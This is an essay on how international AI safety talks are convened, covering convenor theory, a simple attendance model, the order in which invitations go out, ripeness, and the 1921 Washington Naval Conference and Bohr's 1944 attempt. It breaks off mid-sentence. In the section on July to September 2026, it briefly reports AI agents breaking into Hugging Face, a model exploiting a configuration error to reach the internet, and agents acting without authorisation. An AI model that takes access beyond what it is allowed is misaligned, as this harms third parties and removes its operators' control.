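# Who convenes international AI safety talks, and how first meetings come about

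## Convenors, invitations and first meetings: the basics

International AI safety talks are meetings at which governments, and increasingly companies and scientists, discuss how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Topics include AI-assisted hacking, help with building biological weapons, and software agents that act outside their operators' control. The United Kingdom convened the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes about six weeks in 2026 in which France brought AI executives into the G7 leaders' meeting, the United Nations gathered its 193 member states in Geneva, and China prepared a large conference in Shanghai.

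Each of these meetings had a convenor, the person, government or body that issues the invitation and in whose name the meeting takes place. Some convenors rely on prestige, some on the power to disadvantage those who stay away, and some on control of something their guests want.

A first meeting is the first time a given set of parties meets on a given subject, whether or not they negotiate anything. The leaders of the G7, a club of large industrial democracies, had held 51 summits before they met at Évian in June 2026, but their working lunch there with the heads of AI companies counts as a first meeting, since Tanner and colleagues call France's invitation to the executives unprecedented.

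### What a convenor decides

In *The Powerful Role of Convener* (2021), a short training talk from Portland State University, Steve Greenwood of the National Policy Consensus Center begins by pointing out that somebody has to invite the parties to a meeting, and that not everybody can. Greenwood also describes the convenor as a champion and spokesperson who unifies the parties and shapes the issues. Shaping the issues matters most for AI talks. A convenor chooses the subject, the place, the guests and how senior they should be, and often drafts the text it hopes they will endorse.

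King Charles III set most of the terms for a meeting on 17 September 2026. According to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the subject was how AI can benefit society, and the place was Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of the king's charity. The guests were Britain's AI minister and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the chip company Nvidia. The king had less control over how senior those representatives were. OpenAI's was to be its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and a host who would prefer the chief executive can do little except ask again.

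Choosing the subject can mean overruling some of the guests. Before the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes on the agenda. Hosts of the AI summits that followed Bletchley have also been free to choose the subject. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written during the February 2026 New Delhi summit, observes that safety and security once defined the series' agenda and now compete with promises to spread the technology faster.

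Much of this work belongs to what diplomats call pre-negotiation, the contacts in which parties decide whether to negotiate, with whom and about what. Berridge's textbook *Diplomacy* (2022) divides it into three questions: whether formal talks are worthwhile, what goes on the agenda and in which order, and what procedure to follow. Procedure covers secrecy, venue, timing, whether the parties talk directly, and the level, size and composition of delegations. A convenor who sends an invitation with a date, a place and a programme has answered most of these questions alone, though the guest can ask for changes or decline.

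In *Pre-Negotiation Phase*, Saunders (1984) drew on the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty to divide the negotiating process into four stages: defining the problem, committing to a negotiated settlement, arranging the negotiation, and negotiating. He argued that the first three stages may take more time and effort than the talks themselves. AI safety meetings do not always follow this order, and some bring parties together before they share any definition of the problem.

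### Invitation, attendance, signature and compliance

News reports tend to conflate invitation, attendance, signature and compliance. An invitation is evidence only of what the convenor wanted. Attendance means that the invitee thought the meeting was worth the trip, or that staying away would be worse. Signing puts the invitee's name to a text. Compliance means doing what the text says, usually months later, when far fewer reporters are covering the subject.

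Relations between Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026 show that an invitation, a visit and an agreement can all come before a working arrangement. President Xi Jinping came to Washington by invitation in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two leaders then agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They announced this in separate government statements, which served in place of a signature. In mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. ("SI", for "super intelligence", has been the US government's name for AI since September 2026.) Seven weeks is a short time to build such a channel, so this may be only a delay.

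Governments also attend at different levels. The United States took part in the UN's Geneva meeting at working level, with remarks from a senior adviser in the White House science office, which commits a government to much less than a visit from the president would. Some countries also participate without signing anything. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, held a summit in Washington in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories of its founding declaration and more than a dozen further "affiliate" countries that participated.

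### What a meeting can produce

The talks usually produce a declaration, a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. The Pax Silica text is one example. A declaration can still matter, because a government that breaks it looks unreliable and officials may use its wording in later drafts.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. There is no global treaty on AI safety, and few observers expect one soon. Chatham House describes the idea as a distant dream. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says even a two-country arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

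Companies cannot sign treaties, but they can make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or regulator enforces as such. American policy relies heavily on these commitments. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which AI developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain new models before release, and it expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

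An unofficial dialogue, also called track two, brings together scientists, former officials or other experts who do not speak for their governments. The name contrasts with "Track I" diplomacy, which *Effective Transnational Negotiations* (2014) defines as countries negotiating directly with one another. Participants can test ideas that a serving diplomat could not voice, but they cannot commit anyone to them.

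### Who has to be in the room

The United States and China are the most important governments to involve. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose figures Tanner and colleagues report, estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, with all other countries sharing the remaining tenth. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power, so an agreement without these two countries would not cover most of the relevant activity. Chatham House also calls a global agreement without their buy-in a non-starter, but argues that smaller, regional and scientist-led gatherings are better places to work out solutions, which large meetings can then adopt. Other parties can therefore draft and test proposals without the United States and China, but need both countries to make them effective.

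The next group is the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They know what their unreleased models can do and what went wrong in testing, and outsiders mostly learn of this when the companies choose to tell them. At a closed expert discussion in July 2026, participants complained that they could see little of the laboratories' internal safety practice beyond published documents. Outside review only partly solves this problem. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*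 (2026).

A wider circle of states controls things that the two large powers and the companies need:

- **Chips and materials.** Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, all members of Pax Silica, supply machines, components or memory for advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced ones. China has a hold of its own here through its export rules on critical minerals such as gallium and germanium.
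- **Markets.** The European Union can set conditions for companies that want to sell there, as it does through its AI Act, though it has put off the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.
- **Testing expertise.** An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the Associated Press describes it as well regarded. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

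Companies are unusual participants in these talks, because in ordinary diplomacy states negotiate and sign agreements while firms lobby from outside or advise a delegation. A government that accepts limits on its missiles can carry out the promise itself because it owns them. But a government may promise caution about AI systems that it neither built nor fully understands, and under the American order of June 2026, the US government has no licence to withhold from a developer that refuses to cooperate. Convenors have therefore started to include companies alongside governments. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 members that includes both heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. This brings in people who know the systems and can change them, but it also lets private firms take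 part in discussing rules that could restrict them.

### The events of July to September 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 form the background to several of the meetings in this history. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the break-in as one of two signs of growing risk. The other was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety.

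In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry might need to slow its work. Within days Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, answered that slowing down was "well worth the cost". Later that month another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

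The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That was two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so these incidents did not start the official talks, but they probably gave the two governments something concrete to discuss. By early September, Washington wanted to talk about jointly monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, has warned that if stray agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

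### The evidence and its main gap

Information about these meetings comes from official statements, lists of attendees and signatories, press reports, participants' recollections and the companies' own announcements, all of which have faults. Official accounts can be one-sided. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, for example, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* relied solely on the Chinese summary to describe the pledge of greater cooperation on AI, because Washington had not yet published its own. Press reports on preparations often rest on unnamed officials. Unofficial dialogues commonly forbid participants to reveal who said what. A company that reports on its own safety failures chooses what to include.

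Meetings that happened leave records, but refused or abandoned invitations mostly do not. Suppose one government has hosted five AI meetings after proposing six, and another has hosted five after proposing fifty. Their public records would look the same, so a reader would rate them equally good at convening. The missing records also distort explanations of why convenors succeed. If every known convenor were prestigious, that would not show much about whether prestige helps unless we also knew how often prestigious hosts had failed.

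Secrecy explains much of this. Berridge notes that the preliminaries usually stay informal and "well out of the public gaze", especially between two states, and neither a host whose invitation was refused nor the guest who refused it has much reason to publicize the refusal. Scholars of international agreements face a similar problem at the next stage, when governments may or may not reach an agreement. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, in *International Nonregimes*, urged researchers to study subjects on which governments never concluded a regulatory agreement, such as tactical nuclear weapons and deforestation, as well as those on which they did. Ghosn, in *Getting to the Table and Getting to Yes*, gives a reason to study the stage before talks too, since what brings states to the table may affect the outcome.

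Even a published list of signatories can leave it unclear whether those absent declined or were never invited. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. All ten belonged to Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by then, and readers of VOA's account cannot tell whether the others turned down an invitation or never received one. Absences are easier to interpret at large forums with a fixed membership, because everyone knows who could have come. When the United States skipped the leaders' part of the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, its absence was public. An unanswered letter proposing a private meeting between two laboratories would leave no public record.

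## Theories of why parties accept an invitation

Refused invitations leave so few records that nobody can count which hosts succeed, so explanations of why parties attend rely heavily on theory. Most of that theory comes from research on American local government, small-group psychology and the mediation of wars. These subjects are far from AI safety, but the theory is still useful for working out what an invitee considers before replying.

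### Prestige, coercion and resources

A prestige convenor's standing makes it an honour to attend and awkward to refuse. *The Role of Convener*, an American guide for people who organise public problem-solving, observes that guests sometimes come mainly because the host's stature makes them feel they are doing something important. Guests may also get something at the meeting that they could not arrange for themselves. According to Tanner and colleagues, the AI executives at the Évian lunch could discuss regulation with the G7 leaders. That opportunity gives a company that expects new rules good reason to attend.

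Convening talks brings prestige for little money, but it limits the convenor's freedom of action. The guide recommends a host with "no particular ax to grind", who directs the discussion without dominating it. A government with firm views on AI policy may find this hard, and guests who suspect that it has already written the conclusions can stay away or send someone junior. One remedy is to share the role. The guide gives the example of an advocacy group in Arkansas that expected trouble in getting people to discuss energy policy, so it formed a steering committee of utilities, social service agencies and the state regulator to convene the forums.

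A host can also lose authority during the meeting. *Negotiating Authority in Facilitation Practice* (Westin and Montgomerie, 2024) describes authority as influence that people accept without asking for arguments. The paper opens with a meeting about how to measure a predator population, where a campaigner who does not recognise the numbers interrupts the facilitator. From then on the facilitator needs reasons, or at least the group's patience. A palace venue or a presidential invitation may persuade people to attend, but it will not settle an argument about test results.

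A coercive convenor can penalise those who stay away. Within one country, an order may be enough. *More Than a One-Trick Pony* (McNamara and Morris, 2012) reports that an executive order required certain state agencies to take part in Virginia's programme to protect its coast. Nonprofit groups and private firms joined too, though the order did not name them. No government can issue such an order to another, so a coercive convenor of AI talks would have to threaten measures such as tariffs or export controls.

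Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a failed threat harms whoever made it. The convenor must then either carry it out, perhaps by cutting off its own companies' sales, or lose credibility. Guests who attend because of a threat may also contribute nothing. A government strong enough to coerce others may not bother with a meeting. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* describes an approach that gives international regimes a low priority and relies on domestic regulation and its effects abroad, for instance through export controls on chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

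The prospect of government regulation is a milder kind of pressure. Westin and Montgomerie cite research in which it pushed parties to look for a collaborative solution instead. Nobody has to threaten a particular guest, because staying away means leaving the rules to others.

A resource convenor controls something the invitees want and ties it to attendance. Many governments in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure, training data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules, and Chatham House points out that they depend on the United States or China for the technology. Either country could probably attract many of them to a meeting by offering that access. But as Schelling also noted, a promise that succeeds has to be kept, so the convenor must deliver to everyone who came. It may attract guests who care more about the chips than about safety, and a rival may outbid it.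 Once it has delivered, it needs new resources to offer at the next meeting.

Convenors mix these methods. The American guide describes a state legislator who brought competing schools, colleges and businesses together on workforce training. He had the standing to invite them, then used what the guide calls "political muscle" to keep them there. Whether a convenor is offering a resource or making a threat can also depend on what the guest already has. Offering chips to a country that has none is a reward, while hinting that a regular customer might lose its supply is coercion.

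### Published schemes that come close

No published scheme appears to sort convenors into exactly these three kinds, so this is a working classification. The closest existing scheme is in *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), where the sociologist Amitai Etzioni distinguished coercive power, remunerative power and normative power, which includes control over esteem and prestige. He compared existing studies of organisations such as prisons, factories and churches to explain why people at the bottom comply. His categories closely match the ones used here, but invited governments, unlike prisoners, can decline, and often the convenor can do nothing about it.

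Jill Purdy's 2012 framework, which Westin and Montgomerie summarise, is closer to this subject. She lists authority, resources and discursive legitimacy as sources of power in collaborative governance, where agencies, firms and citizens' groups make public decisions together. Discursive legitimacy is roughly the standing to speak for an issue. It overlaps with prestige, but a small scientific body may have this standing and still lack the prestige that attracts a head of government. Purdy was also assessing the power of everyone in the process, including those invited.

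The best-known scheme specifically for convenors comes from *Toward a Comprehensive Theory of Collaboration* (1991), by the management scholars Donna Wood and Barbara Gray. It distinguishes four modes of convening by whether the convenor has formal authority or only informal influence, and whether the parties asked for its help or the convenor took the initiative.

| | The parties ask the convenor to act | The convenor takes the initiative |
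|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Legitimation | Mandate |
| Informal influence | Facilitation | Persuasion |

Wood and Gray worked from the studies in a special issue on collaboration between organisations. In their companion piece, *Collaborative Alliances* (1991), they applied six bodies of theory to the same field, from resource dependence to political theory. Mandate resembles coercion, and the other modes depend mostly on some form of standing. The table has no separate category for convenors who pay for attendance, but it does include who wanted the meeting, which the three kinds leave out. Most AI summits would fall under persuasion, because the host volunteers and has no authority over foreign governments. A host whom both Washington and Beijing had asked to step in would have a much easier start.

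*Conveners or Champions of Collaboration in the Public Sector* (Vaz and Dorado, 2002) describes how persuasion works in practice. Two South African departments, the National Treasury and the one responsible for local government, disagreed about how to finance municipalities. The American aid agency hired RTI, a research institute, to get them to coordinate, and RTI placed an adviser inside each department. Neither adviser had authority over anybody there, so they could not impose sanctions. Instead, they lobbied officials separately, recruited allies, flattered people and appealed to their superiors. The departments eventually agreed on a joint policy framework for dividing powers between municipalities.

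*Conveners as champions of collaboration in the public sector* (Dorado and Vaz, 2003), the journal version, concludes that effective convenors are credible, familiar with the project and apparently unbiased, and that they behave like "champions", the enthusiasts who push new products through a company. It also suggests that the findings probably hold for other organisations and countries. One success is weak evidence for these conclusions, particularly as Vaz was one of the two advisers and worked for the convenor. South Africa's constitution also required government bodies to cooperate, and American aid paid for the project, so the convenor relied on persuasion but had some help from a mandate and a resource.

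The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven divided power more finely in *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), a theoretical essay that drew on small-group experiments. To explain how one person changes another's behaviour or beliefs, they separated reward, coercive, legitimate, referent and expert power. In their terms, "prestige" combines referent power, which comes from wanting to be associated with somebody, and legitimate power, which comes from accepting that somebody is entitled to ask. The United Nations can call its members to a meeting whether or not they admire it, but King Charles can hardly claim a right to summon AI executives, so his invitation has to appeal to them in some other way.

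Saadia Touval and I. William Zartman studied mediators' leverage, first in *International Mediation in Theory and Practice* (1985), whose case studies include Algeria's role in the Iran hostage crisis. They later listed five sources of leverage: persuasion, getting an attractive offer from each side, threatening to quit, withholding resources, and adding resources to a deal. Fowler (2014), in *Innovation in institutional collaboration*, distinguishes mediators from convenors. Mediators usually arrive after relations have gone wrong. A convenor may passively lend a venue or seek out the people who matter to a problem.

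This literature differs from the others on impartiality. The American guide and the South African study treat a reputation for fairness as close to essential, but Touval and Zartman found that states will accept a biased mediator if it can deliver concessions from the side it favours. AI talks between governments are more like Touval and Zartman's cases than like municipal finance, so neutrality may matter less for an AI convenor than the practical advice suggests. However, their finding concerns mediators who are third parties. An American or Chinese host would be inviting its own main rival, which would get no such benefit from the host's bias.

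### A rule for deciding whether to attend

All these schemes describe what a convenor has. To see what the invitee does with it, suppose that it attends if

pB + R + A > C

Here p is the chance that the meeting produces a useful outcome, and B is what that outcome would be worth to the invitee. R is the reward for attending, A is the harm from being absent, and C is the burden of attending, including political embarrassment and officials' time. Prestige and resources mostly raise R. Coercion raises A, and so does knowing that others will make decisions at the meeting whether or not the invitee attends.

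The numbers in the table are invented, and so is the unit.

| Change | pB + R + A | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.1, B = 10, R = 1, A = 0) | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 4 | Refuses |
| Reward for attending rises to 3.5 | 1 + 3.5 + 0 = 4.5 | 4 | Attends |
| Cost of absence rises to 2.5 | 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 4 | Attends |
| Convenor adds chips worth 3, on condition of attending | 1 + 4 + 0 = 5 | 4 | Attends |
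| Chance of a useful outcome doubles to 0.2 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 4 | Refuses |

The last row shows that, with these numbers, a host could not bring this guest in by improving the agenda alone unless p rose above 0.3.

Even that gives the agenda too much weight, because if a meeting makes AI safer for everybody, a country that stayed at home benefits too. So p should measure only the difference the invitee's own presence makes, which may be large for the United States and is close to zero for a small state. Fowler quotes the political economist Elinor Ostrom on such "social dilemmas", in which everyone follows their own short-term interest and the group ends up with less than it could have had. Small states may still come, but probably because of R or A.

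C depends on who sends the invitation. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States would not join a Chinese proposal, and that its government would be suspicious of anyone who followed a Chinese-driven process. Smaller AI powers, on his account, do not want to risk their access to American computing power. If an invitation's coming from China raised C from 4 to 8 for one of them, none of the inducements in the table would be enough, even though the agenda, venue and gifts were the same.

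The rule explains a party's decision only if someone estimates its terms before the party replies, because anyone can choose numbers afterwards that fit what happened. It also treats a government as a single decision-maker, when the foreign ministry may be eager to attend and the trade ministry strongly opposed. It can still help distinguish between different things that are all called "influence".

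### Why guests come and do not sign

A guest receives prestige on arrival. Once the leaders have shaken hands in front of the cameras, the convenor cannot withdraw that prestige from a delegation that declines to sign. Threats and resources are more flexible because the convenor can make them conditional on signing.

The guest for whom R rose to 3.5 attends, because 4.5 is more than 4. The host then produces a declaration that would leave the guest worse off by 5 if it signed, perhaps because the guest would have to restrain a favoured company. Nothing else depends on the signature, so the guest goes home without signing. Its two choices are consistent, though journalists may call the refusal a failure of the summit.

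Now suppose a resource convenor offers only the original R of 1, plus chips worth 8 to every signatory. Signing still costs 5, so the prospect of signing is worth 3 to the guest. Adding the original 2 gives 5, so the guest attends and signs. If signing cost 7, the prospect would be worth only 1 and the total would be 3, so the guest would not attend. A convenor that rewards only signing gets fewer empty signatures, but fewer guests may attend.

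Penalties need even more care, because they can keep away guests that would otherwise come. If anyone who attended and then refused to sign faced a penalty of 3, the guest with R at 3.5 would lose 3 by refusing and 5 by signing. It could therefore expect to lose at least 3 by attending, so its total would fall from 4.5 to 1.5 and it would stay away. If the same penalty fell on every country that did not sign, present or absent, it would no longer discourage attendance, but it would still be too small to make this guest sign.

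### Why the order of invitations matters

Invitees also consider each other's decisions, which the theories so far leave out. In practice, one of an invitee's first questions is who else is coming, because acceptances by others make a useful outcome more likely and an absence more noticeable.

Consider three governments, X, Y and Z. X will come regardless, Y will come if at least one other government has accepted, and Z will come only if both others have. Suppose the convenor asks them one at a time, everyone can see earlier acceptances, and no one changes an answer. If the convenor asks X, then Y, then Z, all three accept. If it starts with Z, perhaps because Z is the most important, Z refuses. If it then asks Y, Y also refuses, and only X accepts. Of the six possible orders, one brings all three governments, two bring X and Y, and three bring only X.

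If governments decide whether to attend based on who else has accepted, the same preferences can produce a full meeting or a poor turnout. So a poor turnout does not show that governments were unwilling to meet, and a full one may owe much to how skilfully someone phoned the invitees. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, illustrates the general point with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person riots unprompted, another riots after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs to see one rioter is replaced with someone who needs to see two, only one person riots.

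A convenor would prefer to start with parties that will accept regardless of who else attends. *Convening, Empowering, and Integrating Relevant and Affected Actors* notes that some participants are obvious and may need little persuasion because they are already so interested. It also helps if a party can say privately that it will come once two others have accepted, because the convenor can then return to it later and the order of invitations no longer matters. Privacy is useful here because a public refusal is harder to reverse.

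An acceptance does not always attract others, though. If Leicht is right about how Washington views Chinese-led processes, an early yes from Beijing could lead several other guests to decline. Thresholds in AI diplomacy probably depend on which governments have accepted as well as on how many.

### Pre-negotiation and ripeness

Sounding out Z in private is a small piece of pre-negotiation. Berridge and Saunders describe what the parties have to settle at that stage. In a 1989 essay, Zartman wrote that it begins when one party considers negotiating and tells the others, and ends when they agree to formal talks or one of them drops the idea. During this period, each side learns what it might lose by talking, whether the other would return a concession, and whether its own public would accept one. In terms of the rule, the parties get better estimates of p and C. Some will discover that they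 should refuse, which is also useful to learn and easier to accept before the talks become public.

The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that informal contacts build trust, clarify risks and connect people whom formal negotiations often exclude. The wording of an invitation matters too. Cooper, Wang and colleagues, in *The Role of Convenors in Cross-Sector Collaborative Governance*, interviewed members of 26 American education coalitions and found that convenors typically drew partners in by presenting either a problem or a solution. Similarly, a convenor of AI safety talks can invite governments to discuss a problem, such as stray agents, or a solution, such as a hotline. A government that denies having the problem might still want the hotline.

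Preparation may achieve nothing if the moment is wrong. Zartman called the right moment "ripeness", a concept he developed in *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) from cases of conflict in Africa. He argued that parties turn to negotiation when they are in a stalemate that hurts all of them and that none can escape by winning, and when they also see a way out. They don't need to have a particular settlement in mind, as long as each believes that a settlement can be negotiated and that the other side is willing to look for one.

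Critics object that ripeness can often be recognised only afterwards, by whether talks began, so no event could count against the theory. Zartman replied that an observer can look for evidence before talks start, such as casualty figures, rising costs, and leaders' statements that they cannot win. He added that ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for talks. Leaders can waste a ripe moment, so "ripe" is not just another name for a conflict in which talks began. He conceded that the theory cannot predict when a conflict will ripen.

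The reply keeps the theory from being circular, but ripeness is still hard to observe in practice. It depends on what the parties believe, and a leader who privately thinks their position is hopeless has good reason to sound confident. A convenor may be able to test for ripeness only by sending an invitation and seeing what happens.

Meerts's dissertation, *Diplomatic Negotiation* (2014), accepts that talks may never start without ripeness and suggests that the context often has to change first. Zartman co-supervised it, so it hardly counts as independent support. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) makes a comparable argument about AI without using the term "ripeness". It argues that better-designed summits cannot resolve the main players' conflicting aims, and that rapid progress may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. It adds that a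 crisis could create a narrow opening.

It is doubtful that the AI competition is a stalemate. The United States and China both still hope to gain from it, and the leading companies are earning large revenues. Unlike the harm from a war, much of the harm from an AI race lies in the future, and people disagree about how likely it is. On a strict reading the situation is not ripe, yet Washington and Beijing agreed to talks in May 2026. The most likely explanation is that ripeness is a theory about serious bargaining, and a first meeting requires much less of the parties.

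### Can talks begin before anyone knows the terms?

David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, thinks governments can start negotiating a treaty against unsafe superintelligence before they know what would be in it, in response to people who say the technical content is too unclear. He thinks countries that largely share a clear goal end up with strong treaties and work out the details in the negotiation. To start, they need a joint risk that requires action and some prospect of verifying and enforcing an agreement, and Manheim believes experts have confirmed both.

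Manheim compares pandemic and nuclear diplomacy. Governments proposed a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on its purpose, and he judges that the resulting text contains no real commitments. Nuclear diplomacy had a clear aim, avoiding nuclear war, and produced many partial treaties over several decades. The Baruch Plan, a more complete American proposal from 1946, tried to settle international control in one step and failed. Manheim concludes that waiting for precise terms uses up time negotiators could have spent exploring them. He adds that many treaties have procedures for updating their rules after signature.

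Most nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, have not embraced a policy of no first use, so Manheim is wrong to claim in the nuclear comparison that they generally have. Fear of nuclear war was widespread, but governments still disagreed widely about what to give up.

One objection to Manheim is that the terms are not really unknown. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews where proposals made since 2023 agree and disagree. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, proposes an international body to monitor development, with bans on large training runs, limits on research and penalties for violators. The speaker admits that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work would be difficult. Manheim answers that such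 drafts will not dictate what an actual treaty contains. That is probably true, but the drafts can still help an invitee estimate what attending might lead to.

Others doubt that the important governments would ever agree. Manheim's defenders call this premature, because nobody knows what the US or China would refuse until each has seen what the other might offer in return. This argument addresses objections to particular terms, but is less applicable to a government that does not want to begin talks, or that suspects the proposal is a rival's attempt to slow it down.

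It is unclear whether the parties share a goal. Manheim's own account of the pandemic treaty suggests what happens when they don't. Chatham House finds that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. Nuclear arsenals were also expensive to keep, whereas advanced AI makes money, so restraint would mean giving up income. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* tries to avoid these problems by starting with a goal that every state and the main companies could accept, preventing a civilisation-threatening disaster, and building wider cooperation on it later. Almost everyone can endorse that goal in principle, but their agreement may not last once someone proposes stopping a particular training run.

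Vague terms make a first meeting easier to accept. In the invented example, leaving the terms open might halve p to 0.05 but also cut C from 4 to 1, because nobody will have to defend a concession at home. With R still at 1 and A at 0, the left side comes to 1.5, so the invitee attends, though it would have refused a treaty conference. Manheim's case is therefore stronger for first meetings than for treaties, because vague terms make attendance easier but also make a useful outcome less likely.

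## How first meetings on earlier dangerous technologies came about

This section describes six attempts by governments and scientists, made between 1921 and 1975, to arrange a first meeting on a dangerous technology. All but the physicist Niels Bohr's attempt in 1944 led to a meeting. His is a useful check on the others because failed attempts seldom leave a record.

### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

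After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships. On 8 July 1921 the US State Department asked the British, French, Italian and Japanese governments whether they would accept an invitation to talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, a dated summary of the department's telegrams. The department sent the formal invitations on 11 August, after it had their answers.

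President Warren Harding had campaigned for a larger navy. John Maurer of the US Naval War College argues in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Congress forced him to seek talks with Britain and Japan by voting overwhelmingly for them. Britain also wanted to convene talks. On 8 July it proposed its own conference on Pacific and Far Eastern questions, and the United States responded by adding those questions to its agenda and inviting China. The British then asked for a preliminary conference in London, and later for a three-power meeting at Bar Harbor in Maine. The United States objected to both, and by 2 August Britain had given up.

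The formal invitation, published by the White House (1921), offered relief from the cost of armaments. The American shipbuilding programme was the threat behind it, since the United States could best afford a naval race. Harding told a friendly journalist off the record that if the others insisted on a race, "the United States is going to go to it". The invitation was useful to him even if the talks failed. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge expected Britain and Japan to reject the American proposal, but thought they would then get the blame. Harding could then have gone back to Congress to ask for his ships.

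Britain and Japan came largely because they could not afford a naval race. British output fell by 9.7% in 1921, and newspapers that usually supported naval spending demanded cuts. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, also feared that in such a race the United States might demand harsh repayment terms on Britain's war debt. Japan's naval budget had risen more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of national spending, and its government was seeking loans on Wall Street.

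Japan took the longest to accept. On 13 July it welcomed talks on armaments but hesitated over discussing the Far East. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, observed that the press already knew the others had accepted, so "holding aloof" would almost surely turn opinion against Japan. In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*, his ambassador in London, George Harvey, passed on the British foreign secretary's worry that Japan might be scared off by newspaper reports that all the invited powers would decide the subjects together. An open agenda can therefore deter a government from attending as well as attract it. Japan accepted on 26 July, on the understanding that the governments would adjust the agenda before they met. The New Zealand Herald (1921) printed Japan's request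 that the governments avoid "accomplished facts", which probably meant Japan's wartime gains in China.

No invited government refused, but several others complained of being left out. Spain asked for an invitation but did not get one. Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal received invitations in October, but only to the Pacific discussions. Soviet Russia protested that it too was a Pacific power, and its foreign commissar, Georgy Chicherin, declared that Moscow would recognise none of the conference's decisions and would keep complete freedom of action. A convenor that leaves out an interested state gets no commitments from it.

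According to *Washington Naval Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, Hughes stunned the opening session in November by proposing that countries stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap 1.8 million tons of them. Nine treaties followed. Japan's naval planners had wanted a battle fleet 70% the size of the American one, but Japan accepted 60% in return for limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. The arrangement broke down in the 1930s.

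Harding comes closest to a coercive convenor, but he set no penalty for staying away. The United States would have kept building warships if the talks had failed, whether or not Japan had sent a delegation. The classification also leaves out the pressure Congress put on Harding.

### Niels Bohr's attempt, 1944

Bohr, a Danish Nobel laureate, escaped from his occupied country in 1943, learned of the British-American atomic bomb project and joined it. He could not invite anyone himself, so he wanted President Franklin Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin about controlling the bomb while it was still being built. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reprints the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944, which called for an early initiative by the side in the lead and suggested that friendships between scientists might provide "preliminary and non-committal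 contact".

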